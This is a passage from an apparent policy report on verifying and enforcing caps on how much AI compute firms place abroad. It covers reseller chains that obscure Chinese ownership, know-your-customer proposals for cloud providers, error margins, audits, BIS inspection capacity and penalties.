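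Microsoft apparently could not say in advance who would handle a particular piece of data, because its support staff worked around the clock in different time zones. It also appears to have treated some of what it did know as confidential. A regulator with legal powers can demand confidential information but not a record that nobody made, so a share cap based on use would have to require location logs from the start.

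The case concerned office software, and much of the worry was about remote access by support staff. When an engineer in India logs in to a server in London, the hardware doing the computing is still in London. Microsoft was also more forthcoming about Azure, its main cloud service. It offered to commit to storing and processing data for the core Azure services in Britain, with exceptions for network routes, authorised remote access and services that have no fixed region. Customers can often get a promise about location if they choose the right product and ask for it in the contract.

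In May 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, advised the authority to assume that Microsoft would use all of its subcontractors if the authority could not identify which ones it would use. A regulator enforcing a compute share cap could similarly count globally routed capacity as foreign unless the firm has logs to show otherwise. The developer above would then be counted as having 53.8% of its capacity abroad, and it could lower this figure by saving its logs or paying for domestic routing.

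That assumption works for a rule that only separates home from abroad, but it works badly for a set of 7% per-country caps, because the same 200 chips would count in full against every country where the provider has a site. For such caps, the regulator would do better to require routing within named countries.

### A chain from Johor to Shenzhen

Cloud providers can have difficulty knowing whom they serve. Large cloud companies sell part of their capacity through resellers, which bundle it with software or support, bill in local currency, or break a large reservation into smaller ones. The end customer may have no contract with the company that owns the chips.

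Suppose a Malaysian property company owns a data centre in Johor and leases it to an American cloud company, which installs 10,000 H100s. A reseller in Singapore reserves 2,000 of them for a year. The reseller rents 900 of them to a game studio, also registered in Singapore. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns the studio, and a technology company headquartered in Shenzhen owns the holding company.

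| Company | What it has on record | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Property company | The lease, the electricity use and who enters the building | Which chips are inside and who rents them |
| Cloud company | Serial numbers, location, and the reseller's name, payments and hours | The studio's name |
| Reseller | The studio's contract, registration number, payments and hours | Who owns the Cayman company |
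| Studio | Its own work and its immediate shareholder | Which building the chips are in |

Two gaps in the records hide the link to Shenzhen. The cloud company's customer file names the reseller but not the studio. The reseller can look up the studio in Singapore's company register and find the Cayman company, but the Cayman Islands do not generally publish companies' shareholders. To learn who they are, the reseller has to ask the studio and decide whether to believe its answer.

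The studio's 900 H100s amount to 14.2 million TPP, which is above the threshold at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply computing power to Chinese companies. The cloud company's own records show zero TPP for Chinese customers. The studio could make detection harder by renting 450 chips from each of two resellers. Even if both resellers discovered the Chinese parent, each would see only 7.1 million TPP, and only the cloud company could add the two together.

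The same break would let an American developer understate its foreign share. Suppose it rents 300 million TPP at home under its own name and 320 million abroad through a reseller. Its true foreign share is 51.6%. If the developer doesn't report the foreign capacity, a regulator who checks the foreign provider's list of large customers will find the reseller's name but not the developer's.

European food law offers a better model than asking the reseller to give its customer list to the cloud company, which competes for the same customers. The law requires each business to record whom it bought from and whom it sold to. Each company in a compute chain could similarly report its direct supplier and direct customers to the regulator under a shared contract number, and only the regulator would see the whole chain.

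The regulator could then check whether the hours in the reseller's report add up to the chips' total capacity. In a 30-day month, 2,000 chips supply 1.44 million chip-hours. If the reseller reports selling 0.90 million and leaving 0.14 million idle, 0.40 million are unaccounted for, and a customer may be missing from the list.

The cloud company would need less information for the November 2026 rule. Each reseller could tell it how many chips went to customers whose parent companies are in arms-embargoed countries, without naming the customers. The cloud company could then add up the totals to see whether it needed a licence, but it would still rely on the resellers' checks.

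### Finding the ultimate parent

A provider that identifies the customer behind the reseller still has to ask the right question about ownership. Banks usually ask for a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and often use a threshold of 25%. The answer may not reveal the company in Shenzhen. If that company's shares trade on a stock exchange and its largest shareholder has 15%, nobody meets the threshold, and the studio might name only its own director in Singapore as the person in control. That answer would be correct, but the provider still would not know that the studio's parent is Chinese.

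The test in the export rules is instead where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, traces this test to a November 2023 licence requirement for chip exports. BIS confirmed in 2026 that it still enforces the requirement.

Multiplying ownership percentages down the chain can also give the wrong answer. If the Shenzhen company owns 60% of the Cayman company, which owns 60% of the studio, its economic interest in the studio is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. It still controls both companies, because there is a majority stake at each step. A provider that applied a 50% threshold to the multiplied figure would wrongly conclude that the Shenzhen company does not control the studio.

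In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they own at least half. It then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A provider that records the full chain of owners, with the percentage and votes at each step, rather than only a yes or no, can apply any of these tests without having to ask again whenever the test changes.

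### What a provider may disclose

Cloud contracts normally require the provider to keep its customer's affairs confidential except when the law requires disclosure. A binding order from a regulator usually meets that exception, but a voluntary request does not. The order must also bind the company that holds the records. BIS can compel an American cloud company far more easily than a Singaporean reseller, unless the reseller accepted a reporting duty as a condition of getting the capacity.

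Privacy law is a limited obstacle to verification because it mostly protects people and the content of their communications. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company's name and chip-hours are not usually personal data, but its owners' names and its staff's internet addresses can be. The regulation also limits the force of demands from non-EU authorities unless they are based on an international agreement, so an American order for a European provider's ownership files could be hard to enforce.

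In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that sell computing services to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. With a subpoena, officials can obtain basic details such as the customer's name, address and method of payment, and when and for how long it used the service. A regulator that wanted these details every month from every large provider would need clear statutory authority or the customers' consent. Providers could make that consent a condition of renting large clusters.

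Trade secrecy is the more serious commercial worry. If a developer's usage jumps from 5,000 chips to 40,000 in March, a competitor can guess that it has started training a new model. Usage by country could also reveal where the developer plans to launch a product. The regulator can reduce the harm by keeping the figures confidential and collecting them after the period they cover, but they could still leak through its staff or computers.

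Confidential computing encrypts data in memory and protects it while the chip works on it, so even the cloud provider's administrators cannot read or disclose it. They can still see which chips they assigned to a customer and for how long, so encryption does little to obstruct a share cap. It is a bigger obstacle to the November 2026 rule's exemption for recommender systems, because the exemption depends on what the chips were doing.

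A monthly report on the studio in Singapore could list its legal name and registration number, the country of its ultimate parent, the country where the chips were, the chip model and the number of chip-hours used (648,000). The reseller would know its customer and the hours, and the cloud company would know the location and the model. Neither would have to read the studio's files, prompts or code.

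Some providers already handle billing and usage records separately from customers' content. OpenAI, for example, lets eligible customers choose where it stores their content and where it runs its models on it, but those controls don't cover billing details, usage statistics or logs without content. These records can be in a different country from the chips, so a regulator should specify which legal entity must produce them.

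### Know-your-customer proposals

"Know your customer" rules began in banking, where they require banks to verify who is opening an account. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying them to AI compute in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the US government to set a threshold high enough to exempt most customers. Providers would check customers above it, keep records and report high-risk ones. They argued in part that a cloud company can cut off access at any time, while a government has little control over a chip once it has left the country.

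Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), arguing that providers could use technical information they already had to estimate how much compute a customer had used, and often to tell whether it was training a model or running one. The amount is easier to estimate because it follows from the number of chips and how long they were used. Providers have to infer the type of work from patterns such as network traffic, which a customer could try to change to disguise what it was doing. A share cap requires only the amount, the location and the customer's identity, so providers would not need to infer the type of work.

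In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to run a written programme for identifying foreign customers. The programme would have covered customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and providers would have had to verify the identities of customers and their beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran such programmes, and to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

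Under the proposal, the reseller in the Johor chain would have had to identify the studio, and Commerce could have asked the cloud company for details of the reseller's programme. That would have fixed the first break in the chain, but the second might have remained, because the proposal defined beneficial owners as individuals with substantial control or at least a 25% interest.

The proposal would have been much less useful for the majority test. It concerned foreign customers, whereas the firms under that test are American. It also would not have required regular reports of how many chips each customer used in each country. A drafter could borrow its method of checking identity but would have to add reporting on chip quantities and locations, and include domestic customers.

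The proposed rule appears never to have been finalized. It rested partly on an executive order that Donald Trump issued in January 2021, at the end of his first term, which called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The duty to report AI training came from Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order stayed in effect, but it calls for a rule to be written and does not itself require cloud companies to check their customers' identities.

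American providers therefore still seem to have no general duty to verify every customer, but they have a strong reason to check some. Under BIS's standing guidance, exporters may normally rely on what a customer says unless there are warning signs, and they must not avoid learning inconvenient facts. The November 2026 rule's licence requirement also depends on what a company knows. Morrison Foerster advise data-centre operators and cloud providers to reassess their customer checks.

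A duty based on knowledge is weaker than a duty to find out. The American cloud company in Johor might see no warning signs, since its customer is a Singaporean reseller that pays on time. If it asked the reseller to name its customers' parent companies and the reseller refused, the refusal would be a warning sign. A company that never asks may therefore be in a better legal position than one that asks and gets a bad answer, at least until BIS shows that it deliberately avoided asking.

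Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that under BIS's 2026 guidance on parent companies, genuine data-centre operators need not stop using or servicing their existing chips until further notice. The November rule is stricter about continued service above the threshold. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements in that rule about the legal status of earlier Chinese remote access "contestable", so providers may argue over what they should have known before November.

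Congress could add a firmer duty through the customer checks in the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act or the remote-access licences in the defence bill. Either would give the regulator a usage total for each developer only if the regulations Commerce wrote afterwards required one.

### Cost, privacy and foreign providers

Cloud companies object that identity checks are expensive and slow. A student who rents one H100 for ten hours at $2.50 an hour pays $25, and no provider can afford to investigate the ownership and nationality of such a small customer. This was a strong objection to the January 2024 proposal, which covered ordinary cloud services as well as large AI clusters, but it is a much weaker objection to a rule for large users. A company that rents 100 H100s for a year at the same price pays about $2.2 million, so a $5,000 check would add 0.2% to its bill.

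A customer can stay under a threshold by using several accounts. Someone who wants 1,000 chips could open 20 accounts with 50 each. The provider can look for accounts that share payment details or administrators, or for network connections between their machines. These checks work better when the accounts are used to train one large model than when they answer users' requests, which each account can do independently. Accounts spread across several providers are even harder to link, and only the regulator could match them.

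The privacy objection is that the government would acquire a register of who is computing what, which officials could misuse or thieves could steal. Limiting the report to companies with large reservations keeps most individuals out of it, and leaving out content keeps it from showing what customers compute. Providers could keep passports and other identity papers and send the regulator only the result of the check. A later government could still lower the threshold, so a limit in the statute would be better protection than a promise in guidance.

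The third objection is that customers will move to foreign providers that ask fewer questions. A Chinese customer could do this by renting from a Chinese cloud or from a company in a third country with lax checks. For this reason, Egan and Heim recommended working with other governments. The United States also has some influence over foreign clouds that want American chips, because it can make customer checks a condition of an export licence. That influence shrinks as other countries make better chips.

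An American developer under the majority test has less to gain from moving. If the test counted rented chips, those it rented from a foreign provider would still count as its own capacity abroad, and it would have to report them whether or not the provider did. To keep them out of the count, it would have to hide them. Renting 10,000 H100s at $2.50 an hour each costs $219 million a year, so the developer would also have to explain the payments to its accountants. A regulator that cannot get records from the foreign provider can start with the developer's bank statements and contracts.

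## From evidence to a finding and a penalty

At the end of an inquiry, a regulator has the firm's reported share, chips whose location it has confirmed, others whose location it could not confirm, and a rough estimate of how many the firm may have left out. None of these figures is exact, so whether the regulator can decide if the firm broke the cap depends on how close the firm is to its limit and which errors remain.

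### How much error each cap can bear

Two errors matter most. The firm may have chips in the capped place that it hasn't declared at all, or chips there that it reports as being somewhere else. Let s be the reported share and c the cap. Let u be the undeclared chips and m the misplaced ones, both as fractions of the firm's reported total. Then

true share = (s + u + m) / (1 + u)

and, by the same algebra as the headroom formula, the firm is within its cap as long as

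(1 − c) × u + m ≤ c − s

An American firm that reports 46% of its compute abroad under the majority test is four points below its limit. If its only error is undeclared chips abroad, it breaks the cap when those chips exceed 0.04 / 0.5, or 8%, of its reported total. A firm that reports 6% in a country with a 7% cap breaks that cap when its undeclared chips there exceed 0.01 / 0.93, or about 1.1%. If the firm instead declares the chips but reports the wrong location, the thresholds fall to 4% and 1%, because correcting the location raises the share without raising the total.

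For a firm with a reported total of 1,000 million TPP, this means the following numbers of H100s.

| Error that would break the cap | 46% reported, 50% cap | 6% reported, 7% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips in the capped place | About 5,050 | About 680 |
| Chips there but reported elsewhere | About 2,530 | About 630 |

Finding undeclared chips is about equally demanding under the two caps, even though the figures for the 7% cap are much smaller. The 680 undeclared chips would be about 18% of what the firm reports in that country, and the 5,050 chips would be about 17% of what the other firm reports abroad.

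The caps differ much more on misplaced chips. Under the majority test, over 7% of the firm's domestic list would have to be false, while under the 7% cap, only about 1% of everything it lists outside that country would have to be.

The regulator can also work out the highest reported share it could accept with a given quality of evidence. Suppose it has sampled the chips that the firm lists outside the capped place and found every one. With 59 checks it can be 95% confident that no more than 5% are missing, and with 299 checks, no more than 1%. Suppose also that manufacturers' sales records show that undeclared chips are at most 15% of what the firm reports in the capped place in the weaker case, and at most 5% in the stronger one. If the regulator assumes the worst about everything still in doubt, it can clear firms up to these shares.

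| Cap | Weaker evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43.9% | 48.3% |
| 25% | 18.8% | 23.4% |
| 7% | 1.8% | 5.8% |

With the weaker evidence, the majority test still works for most firms that aren't trying to use their whole allowance, but the 7% cap hardly works, because a firm reporting 3% in a country could not prove it was under 7%.

Assuming the worst case is rather harsh when applied to a single country, since the missing 5% could be anywhere. The regulator can narrow the worst case without proving where each chip is. For example, if a chip listed in Virginia responds to a server in Frankfurt so quickly that it must be in Europe, the listing is wrong, but the chip doesn't count toward a Malaysian cap.

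Honest mistakes also tend to cancel out. If a firm has 20 sites of equal size and each count is typically off by 2% in a random direction, the total is typically off by less than half a percent. Deliberate errors don't cancel, because they all shift the total in the same direction. A regulator that finds several small errors should therefore check whether they all lower the foreign share.

Sampling cannot make up for a rule that is vague about whose chips count. The hypothetical developer that leased servers in Norway had a foreign share anywhere from 0% to 53.8% depending on how the rule was read, and that range is far wider than any of these errors would produce.

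### When the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose a firm reports that 49% of its compute is abroad and the regulator has the stronger evidence. The true share could be as high as 50.7%, so the regulator can neither clear the firm nor show a breach.

The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. To fine a firm in an administrative case, BIS has to show that a violation more likely than not took place, and a range of 49% to 50.7% doesn't show that. But trusted status under the AI OVERWATCH Act is a benefit that a firm applies for, and BIS could write its regulations to require the firm to show that it is under the limit. The same evidence could then justify withholding the status without justifying a fine.

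A regulator could avoid many of these cases by setting a safety margin, for instance by requiring firms to report no more than 48%. The firm with 1,000 million TPP would then lose 20 million TPP of permitted foreign capacity, or about 1,260 H100s, even if its records were perfect. The margin would also amount to a new cap that Congress had not chosen.

The margin is better used to decide how closely to check a firm. Under the majority test, firms reporting less than about 44% could get the lighter check, and firms between 44% and 48% the fuller one. Above 48%, a firm would have to account for nearly every chip individually. It could avoid this extra work by building more compute at home.

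For a 7% cap, the fuller check would have to start at about 2%, so almost every firm with a serious presence in a country would need it.

### Attestation, audit and inspection

The regulator also has to decide who will gather this evidence.

| | Company attestation | Independent audit | Government inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The firm's staff, with an executive signing | An outside firm, usually paid by the company | Officials |
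| Access needed | The firm's own records | Inventories, contracts and a sample of sites | The same, plus the host country's cooperation abroad |
| What it can miss | Anything the firm hides or doesn't know | Chips and sites left off the firm's books | Changes before and after the visit |

An attestation provides some assurance, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime and an executive who has to sign will usually want to see the figures first. But it doesn't protect against errors the executive doesn't know about. In the earlier example of 400 chips that went missing between Texas and Malaysia, each site's account balanced, so an honest executive could have signed for both.

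An auditor would find that mismatch by comparing the two sites' records. Auditors are less likely to find chips that never entered the books, because an auditor hired by a cloud company has no right to see Nvidia's sales records. BIS could get those records and give the auditor a list of serial numbers to look for. It could also choose the auditor, or rotate auditors, so the cloud company can't pick a lenient one.

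The January 2025 rule required outside certification of data centre security, but not of compliance with the 25%, 7% and 50% caps. Under paragraph 14 of BIS's terms, an accredited assessor had to certify each year that the data centres met the federal security standard. Only organisations that had already certified a cloud provider at the highest civilian level could act as assessors. To check the caps, BIS would have had the company's own twice-yearly report and the right to audit it.

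Leaving out a random check of chip serial numbers was a missed opportunity. The assessors would have been examining the data centres anyway, and the security standard already requires operators to keep an inventory of their equipment, so the check would have added little work. Somebody would still have had to combine the results across countries and calculate the shares.

Under the ordinary reading of the AI OVERWATCH Act's "audit or attestation" clause, a company's own signed statement would be enough. The U.S. House amendment of June 2026 also applies the clause to customer checks.

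"Attestation" can also be read more strictly, as an outside examiner's report on somebody else's claim. Accountants use the word this way, and so did BIS in paragraph 14, which says that an outside assessor must have "attested annually" to a company's security. BIS could therefore require outside attestation under the Act without stretching the word's meaning. It could also accept self-attestation from firms far below the limit and require audits of the rest.

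### What BIS can inspect

BIS's enforcement arm is small. Kessler (2026), who heads the bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, in *FY27 BIS Budget*, that the arm had $122 million and 299 positions, with 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. Kessler said its resources were "spread too thin" and asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. The request for the whole bureau was $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that in fiscal year 2024 the bureau had 585 funded positions and no long-term workforce plan.

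BIS's closest equivalent to a share-cap inspection is the end-use check, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether an exported item is where it should be. According to a bill summarised on congress.wiki, there were over 1,400 such checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024. They cover everything BIS controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

A share cap on a few large firms would not necessarily overwhelm this system. If ten firms held trusted status and each had 50 sites worldwide, a random sample of 299 chips per firm would take inspectors to most of those sites. BIS would then need up to 500 visits a year, over a third of its 2024 total. Delay checks would reduce that number considerably, and private auditors could do most of the remaining visits. But many of the sites would be in the United States, and officers posted abroad could not help inspect those.

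The quality of the checks is a bigger worry than their number. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) examined 157 checks connected with Russia and Belarus. BIS's case system lacked supporting documents for 111 of them. Staff later supplied documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the report of the visit. The specialists who chose the targets searched millions of shipping records by hand, each using different methods.

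A second audit, on China and Hong Kong, found 23 checks that BIS had approved but never carried out. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 checks over five years, of which 99 were still open, including those 23. BIS's system could not alert anyone to an overdue check, and managers learned of the problem from the auditors. A share calculation depends on complete, dated records, so BIS would need a much better system before it could defend a finding of 50.7%.

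BIS objected to part of the May audit. The auditors had compared the number of checks with all American exports, and BIS fairly replied that most exports are outside its jurisdiction or carry little risk. BIS also said it had only 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad during the period, supported by two travelling agents.

Foreign sites also raise a legal problem. BIS officers have no police powers in Malaysia or Norway and normally need the cooperation of the host government and the company. The May audit describes staff notifying foreign governments, companies or both before a visit, which gives a firm some time to rearrange its servers.

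If an officer can't complete a check, BIS rates it "unverified". BIS can then put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts the company's use of licence exceptions and adds record-keeping duties (Kurland 2024, Senate testimony). Of the 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 94 unverified, compared with 38 unfavourable.

BIS had picked those targets because they looked risky, so large American cloud companies should do much better. Still, the figures show why a share cap needs a rule for inconclusive checks. If a tenth of the chips that the firm reporting 46% lists as domestic came back unverified, its share would rise to 51.4% if the regulator counted them as foreign, or to 48.6% if it excluded them from the calculation.

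If the firm is American, BIS can subpoena the parent company's records and could require access to every site, at home and abroad, as a condition of trusted status. The firm would then need its contracts with landlords and operators to allow that access. Local secrecy or data laws might still obstruct inspections, and a firm that can't open a site to inspectors could choose not to rely on the exemption there.

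### Fines and loss of status

BIS has become much more willing to impose large fines. Kessler said it imposed monetary penalties of $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and listed a later $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over illegal shipments of chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that government training and outreach have slowed at the same time. This is unhelpful for a new rule that firms may break by misreading it.

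The maximum administrative fine is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000 per violation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, told Congress in February 2026 that this was too little to deter violators.

The formula fits a share cap badly because it depends on the value of a transaction, and a firm may be able to exceed the cap without one. If a firm goes over the limit by installing 1,000 H100s abroad at $30,000 each, the unlawful transaction is arguably worth $30 million and the fine could reach $60 million. If it goes over by retiring servers in Virginia, there may be no transaction value to double. A false report could count as a separate violation, but a $374,000 fine is trivial to a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips. Wilful violations can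 also bring criminal charges.

Losing approved status would hurt the firm more. Under paragraph 19 of the January 2025 terms, BIS could revoke that status for one country or worldwide, and could also deny the firm chip allocations or export licences. Revoking the status for one country suits a 7% cap well, since this stops the firm from adding chips where it has too many.

The AI OVERWATCH Act is less clear. The June amendment orders BIS to create a process for approving trusted firms but does not mention removing them. It also doesn't specify what happens to chips that a firm shipped abroad without a licence while it was trusted, if it later loses that status. BIS would need to settle both points in its regulations, because firms and their lenders will want to know whether a breach could leave a data centre unusable.

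Revocation may be too severe for a small breach. If BIS withdrew a major cloud company's status over a share of 50.3%, it would also disrupt the company's customers, so officials might prefer to ignore the breach.

A more credible first step would be to freeze new foreign installations until the share is back under the limit. Suppose a firm has 520 million of its 1,000 million TPP abroad. It would need to add 40 million at home to bring the foreign share down to 50%. If it adds 500 million TPP a year, all of it now at domestic sites, that would take about a month. Fines and revocation could be reserved for firms that falsify their reports or ignore the freeze.

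Speed matters because of that growth. The inspector general's office noted in May that an export case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close. BIS had opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus during the audit period and closed only seven. If a share-cap case took that long, the disputed chips might be scrapped or make up only a tiny part of the fleet by the time it ended.

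### Objections to checking the caps

Some criticisms of share caps are about whether anyone can enforce them. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), commenting on the January rule a month before compliance was due, doubted that BIS had the resources to implement it and objected to the monitoring and record-keeping it would require. Anthropic strongly backed the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but also asked for more money and monitoring capacity for BIS. The inspector general's findings suggest that both had reason for concern.

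The cost of an audit is a weaker objection. Sending two auditors to each of 20 sites for three days, at $3,000 per person per day, would cost $360,000. At $30,000 per chip, a firm with 1,000 million TPP of H100s has about $1.9 billion worth of chips, so the audit would cost about 0.02% of their value. Keeping good inventories costs more, but a company with that much hardware needs them anyway.

Secrecy is a more reasonable concern, because a complete list of sites and chips would interest competitors and thieves. An auditor could keep the detailed list and send BIS only the totals, the sampling results and the exceptions. This would reduce the number of copies of the list, but BIS could match every serial number against other firms' reports only if it collected the serial numbers separately.

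The association also warned that BIS would count the same computing power repeatedly. Under a related rule, unfinished chips passing between factories in several countries would have used up each country's fixed quota in turn. Those quotas were separate from the share caps, where serial numbers would prevent such double counting.

Host countries may not want American officials inspecting buildings on their territory. Local inspectors or accredited private auditors could do the visits instead, under an agreement that gives both governments the results. If the host government still refuses, the United States can decline to ship more chips there, which gives it a good deal of influence but may be awkward if the host is an ally.

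### Objections to having them

Other criticisms would stand even if BIS could locate every chip perfectly.

The association argued that the 50% cap tied American firms' foreign growth to their domestic growth without helping them build at home. A firm that can't get a grid connection in Virginia would have to turn down customers in Japan. This seems the most serious practical objection to the majority test, and it applies whenever electricity or permits, rather than chips, limit construction at home.

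Anthropic argued the opposite, on the different assumption that chips and grid equipment were too scarce to build at full scale in both the United States and other countries at once. It argued that foreign subsidies would draw data centres overseas unless the US government stepped in. It compared AI infrastructure with solar panels and batteries, which American firms pioneered and Chinese firms came to dominate. It thought the United States could depend on foreign data centres within three to five years without suitable policies.

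If chips are the bottleneck, a share cap does keep more of them at home. Since then, the evidence for the forecast has been mixed at best. Several of the sites for Anthropic's leased chips are reportedly in the United States, even though no cap has ever been in force. But one company's choices can't show whether the forecast is right, and the subsidies Anthropic had in mind could still change where later projects are built.

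Both organisations had commercial interests. The association's members sell chips around the world. Anthropic rents most of its compute, so counting chips by owner would have used up its suppliers' allowances rather than its own. It would also have pushed those suppliers to build in Anthropic's home country.

The association also thought universal status would harm competition by creating a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies, since smaller ones would struggle to meet the conditions. Small firms would have more trouble with the security standards and the 7% cap than with the requirement to keep half their chips at home, which they can meet as easily as large firms. Under the cap, a firm with 3,000 chips could put only 210 in any one country outside the allied group, which may be too few to justify a site.

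The association pointed out that the rule's fixed quotas gave India and Luxembourg the same amount, and that the allied list left out NATO members such as Poland and Czechia. A 7% cap has the same flaw as the quotas, because it treats a country of 1.4 billion people like one of a few hundred thousand. A limit that varied with population or security would be fairer, though harder to agree on.

The 50% figure is easier to defend, at least as a statement of purpose, because it keeps most of a firm's capacity in the United States. But the bill's text gives no reason why 50% is safer than 45% or 55%. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, as supporters can point out, but they are based on evidence about crashes. Nobody has published comparable evidence about how the risk of theft or seizure changes with the share of a firm's chips abroad.

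A host government also has reason to object to a share cap at any percentage, because the cap makes the amount an American company may build in Brazil depend on how much it builds in Texas. Brazil could improve its security, sign agreements and offer cheap power, and still lose a project because a substation in Texas was late. Anthropic suggested letting countries with strong security move to a better tier, which would help with the 7% and 25% caps but not with the majority test, which counts even the safest ally as foreign.

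The association warned more broadly that restrictions would push customers towards Chinese suppliers such as Alibaba and Huawei. Anthropic replied, in effect, that those suppliers were not yet good enough. According to its April 2025 figures, Huawei's newest chip did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. A cap can work while that advantage lasts, but once a Chinese company can offer comparable chips, a customer in Brazil has less reason to wait for an American cloud company.
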